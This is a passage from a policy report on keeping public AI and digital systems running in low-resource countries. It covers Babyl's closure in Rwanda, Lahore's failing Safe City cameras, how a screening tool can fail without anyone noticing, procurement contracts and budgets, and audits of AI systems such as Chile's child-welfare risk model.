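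The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* (2023) found the service still running two weeks later. A former employee told allAfrica that it stopped around 7 September, ten weeks after the delisting and three and a half years into the ten-year partnership.

Patients lost a phone service that handled the two illnesses studied at least as well as ordinary clinics did. *The Medium Matters* (Steiny Wellsjo, Gertler and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using healthy people trained to act out malaria or a common cold, who made 1,071 calls to Babyl and 1,461 visits to 81 ordinary health facilities. For malaria, Babyl's staff were as likely as clinic staff to order the right test. For colds, they were almost 30 percentage points more likely to handle the case correctly, which meant ordering no unnecessary tests or medicines. Babyl's callers also waited over an hour less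 than clinic visitors, and paid about 20% less for malaria care and 40% less for colds. The study covers only these two illnesses, and Babyl did not treat children or chronic diseases such as diabetes.

After Babyl closed, the health ministry advised people to go to their nearest facility. Babyl had reported up to 4,000 consultations a day. If those patients had spread evenly across the country's roughly 510 primary health facilities, each would have had about eight more a day. *Health Services To Move Online, Says Minister Nsanzimana* (Uwayezu, 2025) reports that the ministry later said the sector had not suffered. The ministry credits its own preparations, but the small increase at each facility may explain it. Patients still had to make the trips, and rural users had been saving 2,000 to 3,000 francs (about $2 to $3) on each visit they avoided.

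It is unclear how much of Babyl's phone consultation service resumed after it halted. *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* (2026) dates the halt to September 2023 and describes the system as still under redesign. Steiny Wellsjo and colleagues write that a Rwandan company, Irembo, took over Babyl's operations in 2023, and that Babyl's share of outpatient consultations had risen from almost 10% to 25% by 2024. The disagreement is odd because James Humuza is an author of both papers. Irembo may have taken over the platform without restarting the calls, but that wouldn't explain the 25%. Rwanda has since been rolling out e-Ubuzima, a locally built system described in TechCabal's *Rwanda hopes to ditch paper health records by December with e-Ubuzima rollout*, which keeps patients' records but does not replace phone consultations with doctors.

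### Why Babyl stopped

A lack of money explains the timing of the closure well. The parent company, Babylon, ran out of funds, and the local business did not find a new backer in the month it had. The Gates Foundation had given $2.2 million towards the service, less than 1% of what Babylon lost in 2022 alone. It is unclear whether the Rwandan operation could have covered its own costs, although its managing director was looking for investors to keep it going as a separate company.

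The evidence that missing skills stopped Babyl's service in Rwanda is weak. Babyl employed more than 600 people there, including doctors, nurses and software developers, and they kept the service running for a month after the wind-down email. Some of the technical knowledge may have been abroad, since the former staff who now offer to rebuild the service elsewhere name a software engineer based in London as their technical lead. But the money ran out before anyone could find out whether the Rwandan developers could have managed alone.

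*Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* concludes instead that problems at many levels contributed to the closure. It draws on 20 focus groups and 32 interviews with patients, clinic staff and Babyl's agents, who helped people register and collect prescriptions. The agents wanted better training in fixing faults and explaining the service. All the users over 50 needed an agent's help to register, yet five of the twelve health centres in the study, all of them rural, had no agent.

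These skills and staffing gaps probably kept many people from using Babyl. The interviews can't show why it closed, because they ended in January 2023, eight months before the closure, and the people interviewed did not run the company's finances. Training more agents would have improved the service but would not have prevented the closure.

### Lahore's Safe City cameras

The Safe City network in Lahore, Pakistan, opened in October 2016 with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. It belongs to the Punjab Safe Cities Authority, a provincial police technology body. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn put the network's cost at Rs20 billion in a 2021 report and Rs12 billion in a 2022 report. The smaller figure may leave out part of the project.

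Most of Lahore's Safe City system is ordinary equipment. *The Lahore Safe City project*, by Arup, an engineering firm that worked on it, describes mainly a large installation of street cameras, along with electronic road signs, a 4G radio network for the police and a control room. The AI is software that recognises faces and reads number plates.

By November 2021 about 40% of the cameras were out of order on average, according to officials quoted in Dawn's *Modern policing project in Punjab losing steam* (2021). Ten of the control room's 42 workstations did not work. Seven police-station areas had no 4G signal, so officers there used private phones, which were insecure and kept no recordings. Kamran Khan, the head of the authority, gave a similar figure for the cameras, saying that about 5,000 of 8,000 worked.

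Dawn obtained more detailed figures from an official document in September 2022, and Khan confirmed them.

| Equipment | Installed | Not working | Share not working |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cameras | 7,678 | 2,500 | 33% |
| Facial recognition cameras | 1,000 | Almost all | Nearly 100% |
| Electronic road signs | 66 | 64 | 97% |

If the total of 7,678 includes the facial recognition cameras, only about 1,500 (22%) of the other 6,678 were out of order. The AI part of the network had therefore failed almost completely while most of the ordinary cameras still worked. One official had said in 2021 that the facial recognition software was out of use because nobody maintained the computers it ran on. That would fit the figures, since a single failed server or expired licence can disable a thousand cameras at once, whereas street cameras tend to break one at a time.

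Drivers lost traffic information, and the police lost their view of many main roads. Several newspapers also blamed the faults for rising crime but gave no supporting figures. When the cameras worked, police had used them to trace the people behind a suicide bombing in 2017. Some residents may have been glad that the facial recognition failed, but the authority responded by seeking access to private cameras at 137,000 locations, including shops, offices and housing estates.

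### Power cuts, the contractor or the staff

In 2021 Khan blamed the failures on power cuts and inadequate generators. Within a year, in 2022, he blamed the multinational company, which he said had not repaired the cameras as its contract required. Both explanations could be true, but power cuts alone are unlikely to have disabled nearly all the facial recognition cameras and only a fifth of the rest.

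The contract explanation has some support. *Two years on, safe city cameras still inoperative* (Ilyas, 2022) also reports that the maintenance company had failed to perform. A local partner of Huawei was suing it at the time (ProPakistani, 2022), though a lawsuit between suppliers does not by itself show why repairs stopped. In June 2023, *Chinese firm to repair PSCA cameras* (The Express Tribune, 2023) reported that Huawei had agreed to get 6,500 cameras working by 14 August, about 1,300 more than in September 2022. The report came out two months before the deadline, so it is evidence of an agreement but not of repairs.

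Politics probably delayed the repairs. Ilyas complains that governments changed several times within six months without fixing the cameras, and the authority's managers reportedly blamed their predecessors.

The authority also seems to have been short of money for small items. Many workstations had no headphones, and Khan said that the authority could not keep buying them at Rs20,000 each. Headphones for all 42 workstations would have cost Rs840,000, less than 0.01% of the lower estimate of the network's construction cost. The next section discusses the province's trouble with running costs.

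The evidence of a skills shortage is better than in Rwanda. An anonymous official told Dawn that nearly 100 trained officers had left the authority and that it had hired no replacements since 2020. Losing that many people must have made upkeep harder, but Dawn does not report what jobs the officers did, so they could have been engineers or people who answered emergency calls. The communication officers who stayed were suing the authority to make their jobs permanent, which suggests that employment terms contributed to the departures.

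Missing staff probably contributed to the failure, but the posts seem to have been empty more because of hiring decisions and insecure contracts than because of a lack of engineers. An employer that has stopped recruiting has not tested whether it could find people. Lahore is one of Pakistan's largest cities and has several universities that teach engineering.

India's Smart Cities Mission, a national programme that began in 2015, equipped 100 cities with command centres that resemble Lahore's control room, but they don't necessarily have the same staffing problems. To show that skills shortages caused failures at these centres, an auditor would have to compare each centre's vacant posts with its breakdowns and unpaid bills. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Report No. 7 of 2025* (2025) covers a related service, the Dial 112 emergency line in the Indian state of Punjab, but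 the state runs that line and it is not a city command centre.

The two X-ray systems in Ghana that had no operator show more clearly than Babyl or Lahore how a lack of staff can stop equipment from being used, although a licensing rule was also partly to blame.

### A screening tool that fails without breaking

Well-documented cases of silent failure are rarer, probably because it leaves no obvious evidence. Babyl's callers, by contrast, knew when the service had gone, and Lahore's police could count the screens that had stopped working. A calculation shows how easily silent failure could happen.

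A screening tool's sensitivity is the share of ill people it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it does not flag. Suppose a clinic uses a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 10,000 people, of whom 5% are ill.

The tool flags 450 of the 500 ill people and 950 of the 9,500 healthy people, or 10%. So 450 of its 1,400 alarms are correct, or 32%.

The programme then moves from a crowded district to one where only 1% of people are ill. Among 10,000 people screened there, the tool flags 90 of the 100 who are ill and 990 of the 9,900 who are healthy. Its sensitivity and specificity are still as advertised, but only 90 of the 1,080 people it sends to the laboratory, or 8%, are ill.

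A manager who looked only at the number of alarms would see a fall of about a quarter and might welcome it. Laboratory staff test the people the software flags, so their records would show that the fall is not an improvement. But someone has to compare the two sets of records, and many clinics have not assigned anyone to do this.

The last column of the table shows a worse problem. The share of people who are ill is back at 5%, but a new X-ray machine has reduced the tool's sensitivity to 70% and its specificity to 89%.

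| | 5% ill, tool as tested | 1% ill, tool as tested | 5% ill, tool less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 500 | 100 | 500 |
| Correct alarms | 450 | 90 | 350 |
| False alarms | 950 | 990 | 1,045 |
| All alarms | 1,400 | 1,080 | 1,395 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 32% | 8% | 25% |
| Ill people missed | 50 | 10 | 150 |

The number of alarms has barely changed, from 1,400 to 1,395, but the tool now misses three times as many ill people. The share of alarms that are correct has fallen from 32% to 25%, and over a few weeks a busy laboratory could easily attribute that drop to chance.

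To find the missed cases, the clinic has to test people whom the software has passed as healthy. In a random sample of 1,000 of them, it would expect about 6 ill people when the tool works as tested and about 17 after the decline. A sample of 100 would be nearly useless, since the expected numbers are 0.6 and 1.7. A laboratory that can do 30 tests a day, as in Manila, would need more than a month for the larger sample and would have to put off other patients. Having a radiologist reread the images is cheaper, but it would not find cases that the radiologist also misses.

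The argument that skills are the main constraint is stronger for silent failure than for the other two kinds. To detect a silent failure, a clinic needs someone who understands these sums, has access to both sets of records and has time to compare them. Money helps to pay that person, but more equipment wouldn't reveal the problem.

Babyl's AI triage tool could have failed without clinics noticing. *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* reports that clinic staff said they could not see Babyl's consultation records and got no feedback on what happened to its patients. A nurse who saw a patient with a serious illness that the tool had missed would have had no routine way to report the error.

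The outside check was also limited. The World Economic Forum and a Rwandan technology centre used the tool to try out a set of rules for medical chatbots, covering safety, accountability and transparency. The World Economic Forum's *Chatbots RESET Framework* presents the pilot as questions and answers with the service provider, so much of it is the company's own description of what it did, although Babyl's former staff call the resulting report independent. Bad advice from the tool would have been hard to detect, though none of this is evidence that it gave any.

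### Systems that governments kept going

Many digital health systems in Africa have outlasted the typical pilot. *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence for Public Health Systems in Africa*, a review, names three that reached national scale: MomConnect, which sends text messages to pregnant women and new mothers in South Africa; RapidSMS in Rwanda; and mTrac, which health workers in Uganda use to report by phone. It attributes their spread to government ownership, technology that works on basic phones and a good fit with existing reporting systems. In 2012, Uganda's health ministry halted new mobile health projects until they met its requirements on sustainability and data sharing.

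Reaching national scale does not show that these three examples could survive the departure of a donor or supplier, and the review warns that scale does not guarantee better health. None of the three depends on AI. A text-message service needs fewer skilled people than an AI system because it has no threshold to recalibrate and no model whose accuracy can fall when the patients change. The review finds that the evidence for health benefits gets weaker as the technology gets more sophisticated, and that most studies of AI measure only its accuracy.

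Babyl also worked on basic phones and had the government's backing. The main difference was that a company in London owned it and could decide to close it. *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* draws a similar contrast between Babyl and e-Sanjeevani, a telemedicine service that India's government built into its national health strategy and that has provided more than 10 million consultations. These few cases are not conclusive, and governments abandon systems too. But ownership seems to explain more of the difference in outcomes than the simplicity of the technology or the number of skilled staff, of whom Babyl had plenty.

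Ghana's X-ray systems will be a better test for AI now that the manufacturer's maintenance visits have ended. A new survey of the same hospitals could show how well local engineers have maintained the systems on their own.

### When a neglected system is still worth using

A system that will fail in a few years may still be worth having. Babyl's closure in 2023 did not harm the people it had treated properly in 2021. One risk was that clinics would cut staff while Babyl operated and be unable to take its patients back, but the ministry's account suggests that this did not happen on a large scale.

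Partial failure can be tolerable. In September 2022 Lahore still had about 5,200 working cameras, and each was useful even if others nearby were broken. A city in that position should usually repair the cameras at the busiest junctions first and leave facial recognition until it has someone to run it.

Silent failure is harder to judge, because the system may be doing harm. The less accurate tool in the table finds 350 of 500 ill people. Suppose that without screening, 200 of the 500 would have gone to a clinic by themselves within the year. In the worst case, all 150 people the tool misses feel reassured and stay at home, but the programme still finds 350 people instead of 200. In that case, the clinic would find more cases by switching the tool off only if its sensitivity fell below 40%.

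The answer changes if the alternative is a radiologist who would have found 400, if the 1,045 false alarms use up tests that patients with symptoms need, or if a neglected system leaves medical records open to intruders. A clinic that keeps using an unmaintained tool should at least tell people that a clear result does not rule out illness and that they should come back if they start to cough.

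## Contracts, budgets and checks that keep a system running

Babyl closed because its British owner ran out of money, and the head of Lahore's camera network blamed a contractor for the missing repairs. A buyer can't prevent a supplier's bankruptcy, but it can agree in the contract who owns the data, who pays for upkeep and who may switch the system off. These terms matter most to a buyer with few specialists, which will struggle to work around problems later.

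### How a free pilot picks the supplier

Agencies start using many systems before there is any tender, either through a company's free pilot or because a donor includes the software in a larger package. As staff use the system, it builds up records, settings and connections to other software that make it harder to replace. The World Bank warns that none of this goes through the usual purchasing checks, so the agency may in effect have chosen its supplier by the time it holds a tender.

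Suppose a hospital tries one company's X-ray software free for six months. During the trial, its analyst sets a threshold suited to local patients, its IT officer connects the software to the image archive, and its staff learn to use it. A competitor then offers to charge $2,000 a year less, but repeating this work would cost $5,000. The hospital would need two and a half years to recover the cost of switching, so the first company can charge more than its competitor with less risk of losing the hospital.

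The hospital can accept the pilot under a short agreement that fixes the end date and the price afterwards, and lets the hospital keep the images, scores and settings. It can also run a second product on the same images, which takes little extra work when the images are X-rays.

A hospital offered a donor's package should ask who will pay when the licence expires. According to the Clinton Health Access Initiative's *Unitaid and CHAI cut cost of AI screening software* (2026), many X-ray licences bought in recent years are expiring, and many screening programmes face renewal prices that their countries' budgets cannot cover.

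### What to settle before signing

The buyer should test the software on local cases and make the purchase depend on the result. The World Bank recommends checking results separately for different groups of people and different facilities, since a good average can hide poor results at one clinic. An agency that cannot run the test itself can require the supplier to do it, but the agency should choose the cases and withhold the confirmed diagnoses until the supplier has submitted its scores.

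The supplier should also provide a model card, a short standard description of how it made the model. The card should cover where the training data came from, how many cases it included, whom they represented and how the supplier prepared the data. A hospital could learn from it, for example, that the training data included no children.

A 2025 directive in Colombia requires transparency clauses in every public contract for an algorithmic system, including those of municipalities (Bonilla Prieto, Saavedra Castañeda and colleagues, 2026, *Diagnóstico sobre la contratación pública de soluciones tecnológicas que incorporan inteligencia artificial*). Agencies must also publish each system's purpose, data and developer, and update this information every year. Most of Latin America has no binding rules on buying AI, so a small Colombian city has an advantage in negotiations because it can tell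 a supplier that the clause is compulsory.

The contract should state that the agency owns its data, corrections and settings, and require the supplier to provide them in formats another supplier can use. It should also rule out exclusivity, limit price increases and let the agency hold a new tender.

Two tenders show how much of this advice governments follow. The National e-Governance Division's *Empanelment of Partner Agencies for Deployment of AI/ML Resources* (2025) is an Indian tender for companies that supply AI staff to ministries and states. The ICT Authority's *Provision of Automation Services for Selected Ministries, Departments & Agencies* (2025) is a Kenyan tender for ordinary information systems, such as one for managing legal cases. It follows a World Bank template.

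| Issue | World Bank advice | Indian tender | Kenyan tender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | How the supplier trained the model, and on whom | Model cards and operating instructions | Designs and specifications, if the supplier ends the contract |
| Data at exit | Agency owns it and can move it | Supplier returns it within 7 days if it broke the contract | No special terms for access to source code |
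| Changing models or suppliers | Open interfaces, no exclusivity | Software can switch between paid and open models | No special terms for access to source code |
| Payment held back | No percentage given | 40%, for agreed results each quarter | 10%, until the whole system passes its tests |

The Indian tender is closer to the World Bank's advice, partly because it is for AI. It also favours open-source tools, and staff who want a paid one must justify it in writing and list its full cost. But 60% of the payment is for having staff at work, so a supplier could collect most of its money while delivering little.

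The Kenyan payment terms are weak on training. The buyer pays 10% of the training price in advance, 30% when training starts, 50% in monthly instalments and 10% when the whole system passes its tests. The supplier must report trainees' test results, but its monthly payments depend on approved invoices, not on those results. A city could instead name the people to be trained, perhaps two technicians and a data engineer, so that the supplier can't train whoever is free that day. It could also hold back the last 10% of the whole contract price until each of them has found and fixed a fault planted as a test, without help.

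### Funding a project or a permanent team

A good contract achieves little if the agency has no money to maintain the system once it is running. The World Bank describes two ways to fund government technology. In the project model, the agency lists its requirements, hires a large team of contractors, approves the result after brief testing and hands it to an operations unit with a small budget. The system deteriorates until the agency pays for a replacement, usually at a higher price. In the product model, a small permanent team owns the system, gives suppliers smaller contracts and uses a steady budget to improve it gradually.

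The project model suits AI badly because most of AI's costs come after launch. A grant that pays generously for the first year can leave almost no money for keeping the system accurate.

The Clinton Health Access Initiative and Unitaid, a global health organisation, have negotiated a software price of $7,500 per X-ray unit for three years, including installation, training, updates and maintenance. At that price, the health department with X-ray software in 40 clinics would pay $100,000 a year for its 40 licences. The department's budget below uses the invented salaries from the earlier staffing estimate and leaves out X-ray machines, radiographers, laboratory tests and inflation.

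In the project, a donor pays $300,000 for three years of licences and about $290,000 for a contractor. The contractor supplies the equivalent of the department's 5.6-post team for a year, at three times local salaries. From the second year, the department employs only two technicians, for $24,000. If the department has a permanent team instead, it spends $120,000 a year on staff and $100,000 on licences, plus $30,000 for a contract engineer in the first six months.

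| Year | Project, licences renewed | Project, licences lapse | Permanent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $590,000 | $590,000 | $250,000 |
| 2 | $24,000 | $24,000 | $220,000 |
| 3 | $24,000 | $24,000 | $220,000 |
| 4 | $124,000 | $24,000 | $220,000 |
| 5 | $124,000 | $390,000 | $220,000 |
| Total | $886,000 | $1,052,000 | $1,130,000 |
| Years of service | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Cost per year of service | $177,200 | $263,000 | $226,000 |

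In the fourth year the project needs $124,000, but the department is used to paying $24,000. If the department cannot find the other $100,000, the software stops for a year. The middle column assumes that a new contractor then restarts the software for the same price the first one charged, but the World Bank expects each new round of contracting to cost more.

If the department renews the licences and nothing goes wrong, the project costs $244,000 less than the permanent team. The difference, about $1,200 per clinic per year, pays for people who can repair the connection to the archive and notice missed cases. Hiring the contractor's team for one more year would eliminate the saving, so the permanent team is reasonable insurance for a service that patients rely on.

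A perpetual licence solves only part of the problem. The Stop TB Partnership's catalogue once listed one for $16,700, nearly seven times the new annual price. That included hardware but only one year of support.

The World Bank also reports that, in the opinion of experienced practitioners, most government technology could provide 85% of the required functions at 10% of the usual cost if agencies started small. It attributes this opinion to a 2023 work by Jennifer Pahlka, an American writer on government technology. The saving would be smaller in the X-ray example. Starting in four clinics would cut the licences to $10,000 a year, but the permanent team would still cost $120,000, so the total would be 59% of the full budget. Starting small is still sensible, because mistakes are cheaper to fix in four clinics than in 40.

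A city with a donor's grant can fund the permanent team instead of using the project model. The same $590,000 would pay for the team and the licences for about two and a half years. The donor and the city could agree that the city pays a growing share of the cost each year, so that the budget line exists before the grant ends.

### A routine for a small team

The most useful regular check is for an expert to review randomly chosen cases. The number of cases needed is 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e², where p is the expected error rate, e is the acceptable margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For an error rate near 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points, this gives 384 cases, which take 64 hours to review at ten minutes each.

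The department's radiologist works half a day a week on the system, or about 170 hours a year. Reviewing a full sample every quarter would take 256 hours a year, more than the radiologist has. Reviewing 96 cases each quarter would take 64 hours a year. Each quarter's result would have a margin of error of about 6 points, which would fall to 3 points for the four quarters combined.

Small samples can miss a decline in accuracy. If the error rate rose from 10% to 15%, comparing two samples of 384 would reveal the change only a little more than half the time, and comparing two samples of 96 about one time in five. If 5% of those screened are ill, a sample of 384 would include only about 19 ill people, so it measures the overall error rate much better than the share of ill people the software misses. Measuring that share requires the larger checks described earlier.

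Automatic alarms can catch some problems between reviews. The World Bank suggests tracking the share of cases a system flags and sending an alert when that share changes significantly. Suppose the 40 clinics take 1,000 X-rays a week and the software normally flags 14%. An alarm set at 3.3 percentage points above and below that level would go off by chance only about once in seven years. A single clinic taking 25 X-rays a week would need a much wider range, so it is better to check its results monthly.

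However, the earlier example of a less accurate tool showed that the number of flagged cases can stay almost the same while missed cases triple. The department therefore needs a second alarm for the share of flagged people whom the laboratory confirms as ill. If this share is normally 32%, an alarm set at 26% on four weeks of results would rarely go off by chance. If the true share fell to 25%, as in that example, the alarm would go off nearly three times in four. Someone also has to send the laboratory's results to the analyst every month, and arranging this may well be harder than working out where to set the alarm.

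When an alarm goes off, staff need a manual fallback they can carry out. Reading all 1,000 X-rays at ten minutes each would take 167 hours a week, which is full-time work for about four radiologists. A more realistic plan is for the available radiologists to read the images of people with symptoms first and for the clinics to call the others back later. Practising this for a day each year would show whether it works.

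The department should also name one person, and a deputy, with the authority and the passwords to stop the software. Techpoint Africa, a technology news site, points out that a system can meet every purchasing requirement on paper even if the government cannot see what it does or stop it. For the X-ray software, the senior radiologist is a good choice, since a product manager may hesitate to switch off a system they are responsible for delivering. The system should log every change to the threshold and who made it, which also makes it harder for an insider to tamper with results.

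### Leaving a supplier

Under the Indian tender, a supplier can withdraw with 60 days' notice, provided it finishes its current work and the government agrees. It must also provide an exit plan and help with the transfer. These terms are sensible for supplying staff, since another company may be able to provide replacements. A hospital that has to choose new X-ray software, test it and reconnect its archive may need longer, so it could ask for six months' notice at the existing price.

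But a bankrupt company may have nobody left to honour a notice period or return data within seven days. The hospital is safer if it copies its images, scores and settings to its own storage every month. Once a year, it should check that another product can read the copy.

Software escrow offers some further protection. The supplier deposits its source code with an independent agent, who releases it to the buyer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. The drafting notes in the Kenyan tender recommend escrow where a buyer doubts that its supplier can provide lasting support, but warn that it costs money to administer. For an AI system, the deposit would also have to include the trained model, because the code may be useless without it. A hospital without engineers could still do little with the deposit, and would probably gain more from testing a second product.

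### What strict terms cost

According to the same notes, some strict terms raise prices. Suppliers add a safety margin to their bids if the buyer demands very fast repairs, and penalties for missing many separate deadlines also tend to raise bids. Suppose that good exit terms add 5% to the $100,000 a year for licences, or $25,000 over five years. Hiring a contractor to rebuild the system would cost $290,000, so the terms are worth their price if they reduce the chance of needing a rebuild by about nine percentage points.

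Harsh terms can also keep good companies from bidding. If the National e-Governance Division dislikes the replacement for a key member of staff, it may end the contract, recover what it has paid and claim a penalty equal to the contract's value. A small company could lose up to twice the value of the contract because one engineer resigned. Large companies can take that risk more easily, but they may raise their prices to cover it.

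Some clauses are also hard to enforce. The Indian tender gives suppliers 15 working days to replace someone but counts the penalty from the end of a "10-day period", which a supplier could dispute. The published Kenyan tender still contains the template's drafting notes and has blanks for details such as the amount of liability insurance. These national agencies have experience of large tenders, so a city hospital is likely to do worse with a long contract.

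*Contract clauses*, a guide from the Open Contracting Partnership, which works to improve public purchasing, recommends short, clear contracts. It warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail. For a finished product, it suggests comparing the supplier's standard licence with the buyer's needs, which is quicker than writing a contract from scratch. Buyers can also adapt existing guidelines. São Paulo's metro company and its Hospital das Clínicas tested guidelines described in the World Economic Forum's *Unpacking AI Procurement in a Box* (2022).

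A buyer with few specialists should prefer contract terms that it can enforce without going to court. Withholding a payment requires no action, and a technician can handle a monthly copy of the buyer's data, but claiming damages requires a lawyer, evidence and perhaps years of waiting.

### Rwanda's tenders for solutions

Rwanda has changed its purchasing rules to attract the smaller companies that such terms can exclude. A ministerial order of 13 February 2026 allows an agency to describe a problem and ask companies to propose solutions, rather than list technical specifications itself. *Rwanda Turns Public Spending Into a Startup Engine* (Kamanzi, 2026) describes two methods. In a design contest, companies submit ideas or prototypes, an independent committee judges them, and the winner negotiates a contract. For harder problems, the government pays for early ideas and prototypes in stages,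 and only the strongest get a full contract.

The order drops the large bid guarantees that young companies had complained about. It also lets local companies compete without experience abroad and commits agencies to paying once a solution meets their requirements, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Bidders for the Kenyan tender had to provide a guarantee of 1 million to 2.5 million shillings for each part. Such guarantees protect a buyer if a bidder withdraws, so Rwanda is accepting some risk in return for more bidders.

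It's too early to judge the results. In a health ministry pilot, local companies developed a platform for licensing new clinics. The head of a Rwandan health technology company, who stands to benefit from the reform, told allAfrica that this showed local companies could do high-quality work. The earlier pilots, which began in 2024, included an AI-powered purchasing platform.

Companies keep the intellectual property in what they build, and Rwanda's government gets permission to use it. This helps a start-up sell its product elsewhere, but the permission is worth little if the start-up fails and nobody else has the code. Rwanda could reduce this risk by requiring companies to place the code for important systems in escrow, and by paying for the first years of maintenance in the same contract. Otherwise a design contest could produce a good prototype with no budget to run it, which is the usual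 weakness of the project model.

The new methods also require skilled buyers. Kamanzi notes that procurement officers need retraining and that agencies must define their problems clearly. A hospital that can't say which patients it wants to screen will get poor proposals from both local and foreign companies.

### Buying together

Most cities are too small to change a supplier's terms. Bonilla Prieto and colleagues found AI contracts worth 19.7 billion pesos, roughly $5 million, across Colombia's entire public sector in 2025. Their keyword search of the national purchasing database probably missed some contracts, but even a total several times larger would give one city little bargaining power.

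Joint purchasing can lower prices. The X-ray software used to cost $7,000 to $12,000 a year per unit and now costs about $2,500, so a department with 40 units saves at least $180,000 a year. Public and non-profit buyers in 138 low- and middle-income countries can order at the new price directly from either of two suppliers, so a city doesn't have to wait for its national government.

The Stop TB Partnership's purchasing arm, the Global Drug Facility, is also selecting suppliers of such software. i+solutions' *Diagnostics, Medical Devices and Laboratory Supplies Procurement Notices* (2026) explains that companies must first meet quality and technical requirements, then compete for long-term agreements and a place in the facility's catalogue. This means hospitals don't each have to check every company's general claims, but the software still needs local testing.

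India's tender uses joint purchasing to hire staff. Companies bid a monthly rate for each role, the lowest bids set a common price list, and ministries and states can hire at those rates without holding their own tenders. This could save a small agency months of work. But a single national rate may be too low for Bengaluru, and a supplier that can't charge more there may send its least experienced people.

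Where no joint agreement exists, a city can at least compare prices. The World Bank's *AI Procurement Contracts* (2026) lists 17,865 contracts from around the world. An AI model picked them out of more than 6 million, so some are probably misclassified. A buyer should therefore read the original contract before quoting its price to a supplier.

Several cities could also run a joint tender, managed by one of them. Each city would then sign its own order, with the same rights to export data and change supplier. The World Bank proposes that governments jointly commit to buying AI tools that meet such standards, since suppliers have more reason to meet them for a large group of buyers. The main danger is that every city ends up depending on the same company, so that one bankruptcy or faulty update affects them all. Choosing two suppliers would reduce this danger, but each would get fewer orders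 and might offer a smaller discount.

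## Getting a system audited where auditors are few

A contract can give a city the right to inspect a system, but the city still needs independent auditors from outside the team that runs the system and monitors it from week to week. The auditors examine the data the system learned from, how often it is wrong and for whom, what staff do with its results, and how well it protects personal data, then write down what they find.

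Second-party auditors are outsiders who work with the system's owner or funder, who usually pays them and gives them the records. Third-party auditors are independent of both, and may have only public documents and data they collect themselves. Second-party auditors therefore tend to see more, but their client may decide whether anyone else reads the report.

### Counting the audits

*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) counted fewer than twenty published audits and assessments in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Over the same period, researchers documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone, and a British government study found 524 firms selling AI assurance (audits, testing and related services) in the United Kingdom.

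The count comes from the non-profit arm of Eticas, a firm that sells audits and carried out several of those on the list, so it has an interest in the gap looking large. The total also depends on what is included. Galdon Clavell and Magaard name six published audits: a hospital warning system in Brazil, a teenage pregnancy model and a facial recognition system in Argentina, and three academic tests of commercial face and speech recognition in India. A Chilean university has also published summaries of more than a dozen assessments. Fundación Karisma analysed Colombia's Sisbén IV, which sorts households for social benefits, and LibTech India studied delays in wage payments under a rural jobs programme. Including all of these brings the total to more than twenty.

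The count also seems to leave out medical research. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no fully published audit in Southeast Asia, but the independent comparison of two versions of X-ray software in Ho Chi Minh City, described earlier, comes close to meeting their definition. A search of medical journals would probably find more such studies. But even if the true number were 60, most of the known public systems would still have no published audit.

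The British figure is a poor comparison because it counts firms rather than audits. Only 84 of the 524 firms specialise in AI assurance, and many of their reports presumably stay private, as two of Eticas's did. The count of 234 algorithms is also uncertain, because the researchers who listed them often could not tell which were in use. In Chile, the transparency council asked 18 public institutions about their automated systems, including whether anyone had audited them. It found gaps in the information, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* (2026).

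In the World Bank's survey, 80% of the 24 low- and lower-middle-income countries (about 19) reported having no means of evaluating their AI investments or only basic ones, such as counting how many people used a system. The other five or so reported more advanced methods, but these could be cost-benefit analyses or service-quality reviews rather than independent audits. The survey covers national governments, and city governments may well do less.

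### The child-welfare audit

Between 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a national system in Latin America that scores children by risk so that local childhood offices can offer help to their families. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, who describe the audit, cannot name the country because of a confidentiality agreement. The system is almost certainly Chile's Child Alert System, which the digital-rights group Derechos Digitales studied separately. Both accounts describe 3.9 million children, 280 variables and the same gap in the training data. Chilean officials also told Derechos Digitales that Eticas had audited their system with money from the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB). The dates may conflict, since Chile's ministry described an audit as still under way during 2020 and Eticas says it delivered its report in March of that year.

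The stated aim was to find children whose rights were at risk of violation. No database records that directly, so the developers needed a substitute that the model could learn to predict. They tested five, all of them kinds of contact with the child protection and youth justice service, and chose separation from the family because the model predicted it best. In Chile this category included young people in detention. The model therefore identifies children who resemble those the state has already removed from home. If a child suffers abuse that no agency notices, that child counts as safe in the data.

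The auditors next compared the children in the training data with the children the system scores. The training data included nobody aged 16 or 17, because the developers had followed each child for two years and these teenagers would have turned 18, and left the child protection system, before then. The developers recommended scoring them anyway, on the assumption that their risks resembled those of 14- and 15-year-olds. That is plausible, but the developers could have tested it by following 16-year-olds for one year. They had also left children with no information about their parents out of the training data, but the system scored these children too.

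The headline figure was an "area under the curve" of 0.94, which means that, given one child who was later separated and one who was not, the model gives the first child the higher score 94% of the time. It doesn't mean that 94% of the model's warnings are right. Only about 3 in every 1,000 children are separated, so a model that flagged nobody would be correct for about 99.7% of children.

A caseworker needs to know how the system performs at the threshold in use. The system flagged the 5% of children with the highest scores, and that group included 73% of the children who were later separated. For 100,000 children, the results would be as follows.

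| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later separated | 219 | 81 | 300 |
| Not separated | 4,781 | 94,919 | 99,700 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

About one flag in 23 is correct, and the system misses 81 of the 300 children. But picking 5,000 children at random would find only about 15 of the 300, so the model does nearly 15 times better than chance. A fairer comparison would be with a simple rule, such as flagging every child whose brother or sister is already in care. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't report one, although they found that children with a relative who had been through the agency were almost nine times more likely to get a high score. If the simple rule found 200 of the 300, the 280 variables would add little.

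Chilean case managers take on at least 40 cases at a time and work down the list from the top. At 40 each, visiting all 5,000 flagged families at once would take 125 managers. An office that can reach only 500 families needs to know how many of the 300 children are in the top 500, and it can't work that out from the 0.94 or the 73%.

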